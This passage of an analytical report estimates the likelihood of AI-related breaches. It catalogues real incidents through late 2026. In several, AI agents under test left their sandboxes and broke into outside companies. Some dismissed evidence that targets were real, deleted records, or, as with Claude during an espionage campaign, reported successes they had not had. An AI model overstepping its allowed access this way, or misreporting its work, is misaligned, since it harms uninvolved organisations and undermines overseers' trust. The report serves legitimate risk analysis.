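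The median recorded loss was $90 million, compared with about $200,000 for an ordinary incident. The higher figure describes only the very largest cases and should not be applied to every supplier breach. Stolen or misused credentials played a part in 25 of the 50 incidents, which accounted for 68% of the losses. Cyentia Institute found that damage spread most often through data that one company held for many others, as in the Snowflake and MOVEit breaches. Tampering with software that other companies then installed, as in the SolarWinds attack, caused the largest losses and had the most victims.

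An attack can hit many companies without causing a large loss at any of them. Emsisoft illustrated the potential cost of MOVEit by multiplying 95.8 million affected people by $165, an average cost per record, and got $15.8 billion. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer objected that the same calculation gives the software company Nuance a loss of about $200 million, more than twice what NotPetya had cost it, but Nuance announced no such loss. Insurance executives told him that $1 billion was more realistic for all the victims together. If Johansmeyer is right, an attack through a shared AI supplier could easily cause many breaches that meet the definition of *any AI-related breach* but none that meets the definition of *material AI breach*.

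Verizon's annual reports cover third-party breaches of every size. The share of breaches that involved a third party doubled from 15% to 30% in the 2025 edition and rose to 48% in the 2026 edition. In the 2026 edition, the share was 32% in healthcare, 34% in finance and insurance, and 61% in manufacturing.

These figures include far more than attacks like MOVEit. According to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), Alex Pinto, who leads the research, said that the third-party share includes flaws in a vendor's software because a company's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable. A company that fails to update a program and then suffers a break-in would count, even if the attacker broke into no other company. In the 2026 edition, software flaws became the most common way into a company, at 31% of breaches, which probably explains some of the rise in the third-party share.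 So 48% is best read as an upper limit on the share of breaches whose cause several companies shared. Because it is a share of the breaches that Verizon collected, it doesn't by itself measure how much any company's risk has grown.

### How long earlier technologies lasted before a large breach

Another way to judge the forecast is to ask how soon attackers did serious damage through earlier new technologies. Ethereum, the network that made smart contracts popular, opened in July 2015. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Less than a year later, on 17 June 2016, when smart contracts were not yet widely used, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by such a program, and drained 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million.

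Cloud services went longer before a major breach, though how much longer depends on the example. The file-storage service Dropbox opened to the public in 2008, and four years later, in 2012, an intruder stole the email addresses and scrambled passwords of more than 68 million users. If the cloud means rented computing, the wait could be thirteen years, from the launch of Amazon's storage service in 2006 to 2019, when data on about 106 million people was stolen from Capital One, a bank that kept it on Amazon's servers.

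In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, malware that had taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, to disrupt the internet company Dyn and cut off access to many well-known websites. Connected devices have no single launch date, so the time from launch to this attack depends on the product chosen. It was five years from when the Nest thermostat, an early smart-home product, went on sale, and about twenty years from the first internet-connected cameras.

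These waits range from one year to twenty, and much of that range depends on which starting point and breach are chosen. The sample is also biased, because the technologies that come to mind are the ones with a famous breach. Even a random sample of three technologies would be too small to give a useful estimate. If one of the three had a large breach within two years of its launch, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all technologies that did would run from about 1% to 91%.

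The loosest definition, *any AI-related breach*, has already been met, so forecasting it no longer requires a precedent. Drift lost its customers' tokens less than three years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For *weights theft*, the precedents are a poor match. The DAO's attacker took money, Mirai's operators took over devices, and the thieves at Dropbox and Capital One took personal data. A model's weights, by contrast, are a few very large files that a handful of companies have strong reasons to guard.

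The count of attacks on shared suppliers is a better starting point, but the resulting estimate for AI depends heavily on the period used. Two of the thirteen attacks, Drift and LiteLLM, came through AI products. Averaged over all six two-year windows, that is one every six years, which implies a 28% chance of at least one in the next two years. But companies had hardly any AI products to attack before 2023, and both cases became public in 2025–26. The rate in that window alone implies two expected attacks in the next two years and an 86% chance of at least one. The higher figure is probably more accurate because companies now use far more AI software than they did in 2015, though it depends on two cases and on counting Drift as an AI product.

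## Breaches of AI companies and AI systems

The Drift thieves used an AI product to reach other companies' customer records. AI developers have also lost data, code and control over who uses their models, and attackers have tampered with AI products directly. But few of the known incidents since 2023 involve a hostile outsider breaking into an AI system, which is probably what most people picture from the forecast. Several were accidents, and in others the intruders were security researchers who reported their findings.

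### Accidental exposures

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat histories. They posted screenshots, and OpenAI took the service offline. A bug in open-source software that OpenAI used for temporary storage had sometimes sent one user's data to another. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses, billing addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who used the service during one nine-hour period.

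OpenAI was already a major company, with a reported valuation of about $29 billion. It is less clear whether the bug caused a breach. Strangers saw data they had no right to see, which is a form of unauthorised access, and the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, treats accidental disclosure of personal data as a breach. But nobody attacked ChatGPT, so the bug does not meet the definition of *AI system breached*, which requires an intruder.

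In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. Nobody has shown whether anyone else found the database first.

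This case fits *AI system breached* better than the ChatGPT bug does, because outsiders went looking and read a chatbot's logs without permission. It is unclear whether DeepSeek met the $10 billion threshold for company size, because it belonged to a Chinese hedge fund and had no outside investors, so it had no agreed valuation.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, that mistakenly included a file from which anyone could recover the program's roughly 500,000 lines of source code. A security researcher posted about it the same day, and copies spread faster than Anthropic could have them removed. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release, denied that the leak was a security breach, and said that no customer data or passwords had leaked. The leak exposed the code of the program people use to code with Claude, but not the model's weights.

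The Claude Code leak is a breach if the term covers any loss of confidential material, but not if it requires a break-in. The ChatGPT and Claude Code cases are therefore best treated as arguable.

### Amazon Q, Mercor and Claude Mythos

In July 2025, an attacker inserted instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. The news site 404 Media reported the tampering. Amazon withdrew the release and said that an error in the attacker's code had stopped it from running, so customers lost nothing. The incident still meets the definition of *AI system breached* because an intruder altered an AI application at a major company, but a forecaster who requires harm would not count it.

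The breach of Mercor in March 2026 did far more damage. Mercor recruits specialists to produce and check training data for AI developers. One criminal group had tampered with LiteLLM, software used by Mercor and other victims, and another group, Lapsus$, used the opening to target Mercor in particular. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the stolen data included job candidates' profiles and personal information and allegedly came to about four terabytes. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

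Mercor is a borderline case of a major company, since investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. But the breach also affected Mercor's customers, because the stolen material revealed how Anthropic named and located its models. The incident therefore counts as *any AI-related breach*, since Anthropic was a victim through its supplier and the attackers got in through AI software. It may also count as *AI system breached*, depending on whether the thieves took training data as well as personnel records and working documents.

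On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a limited number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. A small group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model the same day, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information taken from Mercor to guess the model's location.

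Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the access public two weeks later, based on documents and an anonymous source. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group reportedly used Mythos for simple tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid Anthropic's attention.

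The Mercor breach only partly explains the Anthropic breach, though Tom's Hardware concludes that it was the cause. The group learned where to look from the stolen information, but the contractor's employee already had access to some of Anthropic's services and so was partly an insider. The other members had no permission, and they used a closed model regularly for two weeks, so the incident meets the definition of *AI system breached*. It doesn't count as *weights theft*, because using a model through an online service leaves the weights on the provider's servers.

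The LiteLLM breach helped to cause the Mercor breach, which in turn helped to cause the Mythos breach. Anyone estimating a yearly rate from these incidents should therefore not count them as three independent events.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours*, describes Cathedral as a few months old and founded by four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that investors already valued the start-up at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were using its services.

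The agents got in through weaknesses in ordinary business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration, sales, HR and IT, not through Claude or the systems that train it. According to Cathedral's draft report, which *The Washington Post* reviewed, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. The public accounts do not identify the software suppliers or the weaknesses.

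Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It denied that the agents had reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. The company said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same weaknesses.

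The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research, and had worked within Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test certain protections and report the flaws they find.

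They also differ over the 12 hours. According to Anthropic, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the third-party applications. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. The longer period is a better measure of the effort the intrusion took, and the failed attempts suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to get into than its suppliers'. But failed attempts do an attacker little harm if nobody notices them, and Anthropic claimed to have spotted only some of the activity.

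Each side had a reason to present the facts in its favour. Cathedral sells AI-based security tools, so a quick break-in at a famous AI company was good advertising. Anthropic was 24 days from its first day of stock market trading. It is therefore significant that both agree on the central point, that Cathedral's researchers entered Anthropic's internal systems and could see information there.

That point rules out *AI system breached*, even on Cathedral's account. The systems held information about Anthropic's staff and business, and messages about a model are not part of the model. AI did the searching, but the incident otherwise resembles the theft of an AI developer's payroll data.

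Whether the incident fits *AI agent as intruder* depends on how much of the work the agents did. Cathedral describes them as autonomous, but somebody chose the target and, by Anthropic's account, the effort changed direction after days of failure. Even if a person decided to change direction, the agents could have carried out most of the steps. The best evidence would be a full record of the agents' actions, checked by someone outside Cathedral.

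Anthropic's weak point was the connection of third-party applications to its systems, which most large companies also have. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called such connections an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). An unnamed Trump administration official quoted by Tangermann argued that if a newly founded company could do this, China might soon be able to as well. That is plausible for the sales and HR systems. The breach is weaker evidence about Anthropic's most valuable secrets, since by Anthropic's account the agents reached neither source code nor weights.

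### Does an intrusion by security researchers count?

A similar intrusion at OpenAI earlier in 2026 went further into the company's technology. Researchers at the security start-up Hacktron used Claude to help exploit a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's user forum. That flaw and a mistake in the staff sign-in system let them take over employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the company's internal code. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the code included OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

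Deutscher places the intrusion in late June, but Hacktron's own account, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), gives 25 July, which is probably correct. Hacktron published the story on 13 September, about seven weeks later, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*.

Claude played a large part in the attack, but probably not large enough to classify it as *AI agent as intruder*. An earlier version of the model wrote an attack that worked on the researchers' own copy of the forum software but failed against OpenAI's. A newer version, released the next day, quickly solved the problem. According to the published accounts, the researchers carried out the later steps, from finding the sign-in mistake to taking over an employee's account.

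The intrusion was part of a bug-hunting programme, but *The Wall Street Journal* called it the latest in a series of cybersecurity breaches, as Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. OpenAI paid the researchers a reward, which suggests that it regarded their work as legitimate.

There is a good argument for counting such cases, because the researchers used real weaknesses in live systems that a criminal could have used first. The developers of the faulty forum component had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software still contained the old version. Leaving the case out would make OpenAI's defences look better than they were.

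Counting intrusions by researchers would distort the forecast in another way, though, because the number of breaches would depend partly on how many researchers were looking. A company that invited scrutiny would appear less secure than one that threatened researchers with lawsuits. An intruder who reports the flaw and leaves the data alone also causes few of the consequences that people worry about in an AI breach.

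Whether researchers' access counts as a breach should depend on permission rather than intentions, because a breach requires unauthorised access. Access is unauthorised if the researchers exceed the company's rules for testing or if the company never invited them. By this test, the Hacktron intrusion was not a breach, assuming that OpenAI's reward means the researchers kept to its rules. Wiz's access to the DeepSeek database was a breach, because DeepSeek had not invited it.

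The Cathedral case remains unresolved. Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed testing suggests that Cathedral may have exceeded the rules, but Cathedral denies wrongdoing. Also, Anthropic can invite people to test its own systems but cannot give permission on behalf of the companies whose software the agents exploited.

A security flaw becomes a breach only when somebody uses it to get in. In November 2026 the security company Alt Security announced that it had found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the researchers worked in controlled experiments and did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Many of the flaws still had no fix, so they may lead to breaches later.

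### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

As of early December 2026, no outsider is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading company's unreleased or closed model. Companies' model weights have leaked, but in the best-known cases the people who leaked them had legitimate access.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta had already sent copies to many people outside the company, so the most likely source was an approved recipient.

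In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Investors had valued Mistral at about $2 billion the month before, so it was not a major company either.

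Unlike a theft, which shows that a company's defences failed, a leak shows that it trusted the wrong person. The difference matters less to someone worried about how people will use the model, because nobody can recall the copies in either case. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks, eleven months apart, would both have fulfilled a forecast that a developer would lose control of its weights by any means.

The closest known case of theft involved a much smaller company. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells an AI service for writing stories and generating images. The company confirmed the break-in, and files containing the weights of its image model soon circulated online. NovelAI is too small for the case to count, and the break-in happened just before the period from 2023 to 2026. Still, the case shows that outsiders can steal weights. The theft was easy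 to confirm because the files were published, but a government that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to publish it.

The known thefts from leading developers involved secrets other than model weights. An intruder took information about OpenAI's products in 2023, according to Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Linwei Ding was found guilty in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets while he was an engineer at Google. Those secrets concerned the chips and software that Google uses to train AI.

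The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence about the next two years. If confirmed thefts occurred independently at a constant rate of 0.75 a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e⁻³, or about 5%. At the 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one confirmed theft in the next two years would be 78%. The true rate could also be close to zero. A narrower estimate requires other evidence, such as how well developers guard their weights and who is trying to take them.

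### The incidents under each definition

Amazon Q and Mythos are the clearest cases of *AI system breached*. Judged by these cases, a two-year forecast made in January 2023 would have been wrong, unless the ChatGPT bug counts. One made at any time from late July 2023 to early April 2026 would have come true, because the Amazon Q breach occurred within two years of the earlier forecasts and the Mythos breach within two years of the later ones. Forecasts made after that have not yet reached their two-year deadline.

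None of the companies is known to have reported one of these incidents to investors as material. Most had no listed shares at the time, so this is weak evidence of how often an AI developer's breach would be material. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and a future breach there could qualify as material.

In the table, "arguable" means the answer depends on whether accidents or leaks count as breaches, and "if researchers count" means it depends on whether intrusions by security researchers do.

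| Incident and when it became public | Any AI-related breach | AI system breached | AI agent as intruder | Material AI breach | Weights theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, March 2023 | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | No, a leak |
| ChatGPT bug, March 2023 | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Miqu leak, January 2024 | No, company too small | No, company too small | No | No | No, a leak |
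| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | If DeepSeek was a major company | If DeepSeek was a major company | No | No | No |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Yes, through its customers | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Claude Code source code, March 2026 | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, September 2026 | If researchers count | If researchers count | Probably not | No | No |
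| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | If researchers count | No | If researchers count and the agents did most of the work | No | No |

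## Breaches carried out by AI agents

People at Cathedral chose Anthropic as a target and sent agents to attack it. Criminals and spies now direct agents in much the same way. But in several of the best-documented intrusions of 2026, an AI developer or researcher was testing how well a model could hack, and the model got into a real organisation's systems without anyone intending it.

Both the accidents and the attacks can count as *AI agent as intruder*, since the victims never gave permission, but they affect a forecast differently. Attackers pick victims worth robbing or spying on, so they are more likely to target large companies, and better agents give them reason to attack more often. A model under test gets into whatever it happens to find, and developers can make such accidents rarer by testing more carefully.

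### Agents directed by attackers

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. The Star's *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025) lists victims in government, health care, emergency services and religion. Anthropic described the AI as both a consultant and an active operator, so it is unclear whether the agent carried out most of the attack.

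The agent's share of the work was clearer in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at a few decision points in each attack.

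The campaign had thirty targets, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers collected passwords and private data. It said the victims included major technology companies but did not name them. If its account is right, the campaign meets the definitions of *any AI-related breach* and *AI agent as intruder*.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. As the model's provider, it had the fullest record of what the agent did, but it published too little for outsiders to check its account. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes reported successes it had not had, such as obtaining passwords that did not work. An agent's log therefore proves a break-in only if the victim's records agree with it.

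Although Anthropic was a major company and the attackers deceived its model, the campaign doesn't count as *AI system breached*, because they had access to Claude as users and didn't take over somebody else's assistant. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.

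One of the largest known breaches involving AI meets none of the five definitions, because the victims were Mexican federal and state agencies, not companies. The attackers used AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to break in. Live Science reports that the security company Gambit Security described the attack in February 2026 and published a technical report in April. Gambit counted 195 million stolen identities and tax records. The attackers gave the models more than 1,000 prompts to sort the files and decide what to steal, so people seem to have directed the work closely.

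On 15 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced the first breach reported to it in which an AI agent carried out the attack. According to Markovic (2026), *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, the agent logged into a company's network, altered personal data and accessed invoices. The agency did not say when the intrusion took place or who noticed it. Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026) notes that neither the company nor the AI model had been identified.

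The Spanish case would count as *AI agent as intruder* if the company was a major one, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it was. Francisco Pérez Bes, the agency's deputy director, cautioned that the information came from the victim's own notification and needed further analysis, and that one notification could not establish a trend. He added that an attacker's use of a particular model does not mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider. For the same reason, the case doesn't count as *AI system breached*.

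A case Google had described a week earlier shows how hard it is to apply the phrase "most of the steps". According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a group of agents, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator. The agents probably took nearly all the actions, but the attacker had broken in before setting them up, and that alone made the incident a breach.

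Also in September 2026, a published account described card thefts from 27 organisations by attackers who used AI agents. These thefts count as *AI agent as intruder* only if agents did most of the work and at least one of the 27 was a major company. The more victims there are, the more likely it is that at least one was a major company. If each victim independently had a 5% chance of being one (a figure invented for illustration), the chance that the 27 included at least one would be 75%.

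Attackers no longer have to build such agents themselves. ARTEX is an AI framework for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) compares it to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two older testing tools that criminals adopted more slowly. *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a China-linked group that used ARTEX. It also mentions a separate series of attacks on South Korean banks. The largest of these banks exceed the $1 billion revenue threshold, so a confirmed break-in at one of them could count as *AI agent as intruder*, but an attempted one would not.

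### Hugging Face

In the breaches that began as tests, a flaw or a mistake in the test setup let the model reach the internet, where it exploited weaknesses in other organisations' security. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the agent or which model it used, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The disclosure referred to "the attacker" throughout and noted that no usage policy had constrained the attacker.

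Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. During a test called ExploitGym, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and took them from its production database.

Accounts of the dates differ. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the models entered Hugging Face on 11 July and the company shut them out two days later. Both can be right if the models spent the first two days preparing elsewhere. Hugging Face described an intruder moving through its systems over a weekend, which fits the later start. The public learned of the breach five days after the models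 got in, and of its source five days after that.

In those two days the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company recorded more than 17,000 actions, most of which failed. It found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services, which it did not name.

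It is less clear when OpenAI noticed. OpenAI said that its security team discovered the activity internally. Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees first saw signs of it over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's staff checked its systems only after reading about the breach. In that case, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion days before OpenAI, which was running the agent.

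An agent almost certainly carried out most of the steps, but the victim may have been too small to count. Investors valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, and The Stack reports that its annual recurring revenue reached $100 million in the summer of 2026. A valuation of $10 billion would be 100 times that revenue, a multiple that AI companies have occasionally reached. On these figures, though, Hugging Face was probably not a major company, so the breach probably doesn't meet any of the five definitions with Hugging Face as the victim.

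What OpenAI's models did inside the company may count as a breach by an AI agent. By the company's own account, they entered parts of its research environment that they were not supposed to enter. Read literally, the definition of *AI agent as intruder* covers this, because OpenAI was a major company and a breach requires only that "someone or something" gains unauthorised access. However, few people who predict an AI breach have in mind a company's own model moving through its own network, so a careful forecaster would say in advance whether such a case counts.

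### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found intrusions into three outside organisations, the earliest dating from April. On 27 July it told the company that had supplied the tests and began contacting the victims. It published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

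The most serious intrusion involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company in four runs. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a fuller account in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 took credentials from a security company and used them to get into one of the company's databases. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded the system was real.

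The first search had missed some relevant runs. In August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could have searched on that scale. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and the wider search's results on 9 September, about eight months after the intrusion.

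An agent clearly did most of the work in all four incidents, but Anthropic has not named the victims. The incidents count as *AI agent as intruder* only if at least one victim was a major company. A security company that routinely checks new software for malware might well be large, but many are not.

Whether such accidents will continue depends partly on why they happened. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the way the tests were run, because the instructions described everything Claude encountered as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also dismissed good evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

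A rate of 30% suggests that better test setups alone will not remove the problem, but it comes from artificial tests in which Anthropic had instructed the models to hack something. The company also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. These accidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent will break into a company.

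### The same accident at other developers

Other developers soon reported similar accidents. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model altered the internal systems of an unidentified company. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of these incidents, records one in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website.

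Google took longer to disclose its intrusions. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May 2026, and Google knew by July. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It said it had seen no need to announce them because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

All of these intrusions happened during tests by Irregular, the evaluation company that also supplied the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents. Counting those four, there were nine intrusions: four by Anthropic's models, three by Google's, and one each by Meta's and OpenAI's. There may be fewer than nine victims, because Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a real organisation that shared its name with a test's fictional target, and the two may be the same organisation. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's incident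 had exactly the same cause as those Anthropic had disclosed.

Nine intrusions that share a supplier and a cause are much weaker evidence about the next two years than nine independent ones would be. If Irregular and its clients have corrected the mistake, the rate from that source could fall to nearly zero. But the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own test environment, so there is more than one source.

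Some widely reported incidents were not breaches. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 test attempts between 25 and 28 July. Some agents targeted real people and organisations, but did not succeed. OpenAI's agents edited public pages on Wikimedia's sites and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool there. Anthropic's agents sent incomplete visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website.

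The same caution applies to totals that do not separate contact from intrusion. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) counts sites that agents "reached". An agent can reach a website by posting on a page that anyone may edit, so the 12 sites should not be counted as breaches without checking what happened at each.

### WorkOS

Accidents have also happened at companies that are not large AI developers. WorkOS sells software that other companies use to manage how people sign in to their products. An intruder first got into one of its internal sales tools on 25 October 2026 and copied records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system connected to the tool that same day, after the copying had finished.

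The records included customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. As far as WorkOS could tell, the intruder did not reach the sign-in services that the company sells.

WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, said the intruder had used an AI-assisted hacking framework and discussed attackers' growing use of agents. A security researcher then contacted the company and took responsibility. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 6 November, the researcher had been testing ARTEX when the agent left its test environment and attacked WorkOS unprompted. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs. WorkOS has only the researcher's assurance that the data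 was deleted and never shared.

WorkOS and Hugging Face both recognised the intruder as an AI agent before they knew who was running it. Both first described the intrusion as an attack, because a victim's logs show what an agent did but not whether anyone intended it. Some breaches that victims now attribute to criminals may therefore turn out to be accidents. A criminal who is caught also has good reason to claim that an experiment went wrong, so some apparent accidents may be deliberate attacks.

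WorkOS is probably too small to be a major company. Some of its customers are much larger, and the stolen records contained their employees' details and parts of their conversations. If one of those customers was a major company, the incident could count as *any AI-related breach* and *AI agent as intruder*, much as the Mercor breach reached Anthropic. The case for counting it is weaker than with Mercor, because most of the data was WorkOS's own notes about its customers rather than material it held for them.

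### Would the forecast have come true?

The table gives the main incidents whose dates are at least partly public.

| Incident | First known access | Who noticed, and when | Made public | Was a victim a major company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Unknown |
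| Anthropic's first three test incidents | April 2026 | Anthropic, 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Unknown |
| Google's three test incidents | May 2026 | Google, by July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026; source on 21 July | Probably not, but OpenAI was |
| Spanish company | Not published | Not published | 15 September 2026 | Unknown |
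| WorkOS | 25 October 2026 | WorkOS, 30 October 2026 | 2 November 2026; source on 6 November | Probably not |

None of these incidents is known to be a *material AI breach*, and none involved *weights theft*. The result of the backward test for *AI agent as intruder* depends on how much evidence the forecaster requires.

If Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is enough to satisfy the forecast, a two-year forecast made at any time from mid-November 2023 to mid-November 2025 came true. One made earlier in 2023 failed, because no known case became public before its deadline. Forecasts made since the campaign became public have not yet reached their deadlines.

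Only two candidate cases involve a named major company, and both are open to dispute. In the first, OpenAI's models strayed through the company's own research environment in July 2026. The second involves Anthropic, and it qualifies if Cathedral's agents did most of the work and had no permission. If the OpenAI case counts, two-year forecasts made from late July 2024 onwards are correct.

If the forecaster also requires a hostile attacker, no public case qualifies, and every two-year forecast whose deadline has passed was wrong. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such breach has happened, because there are dozens of known victims whose size is not public. These are the victims of the nine intrusions from Irregular's tests, the 27 organisations that lost card data, and the Spanish company.

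## What share of breaches involves AI, and whether the rate is rising

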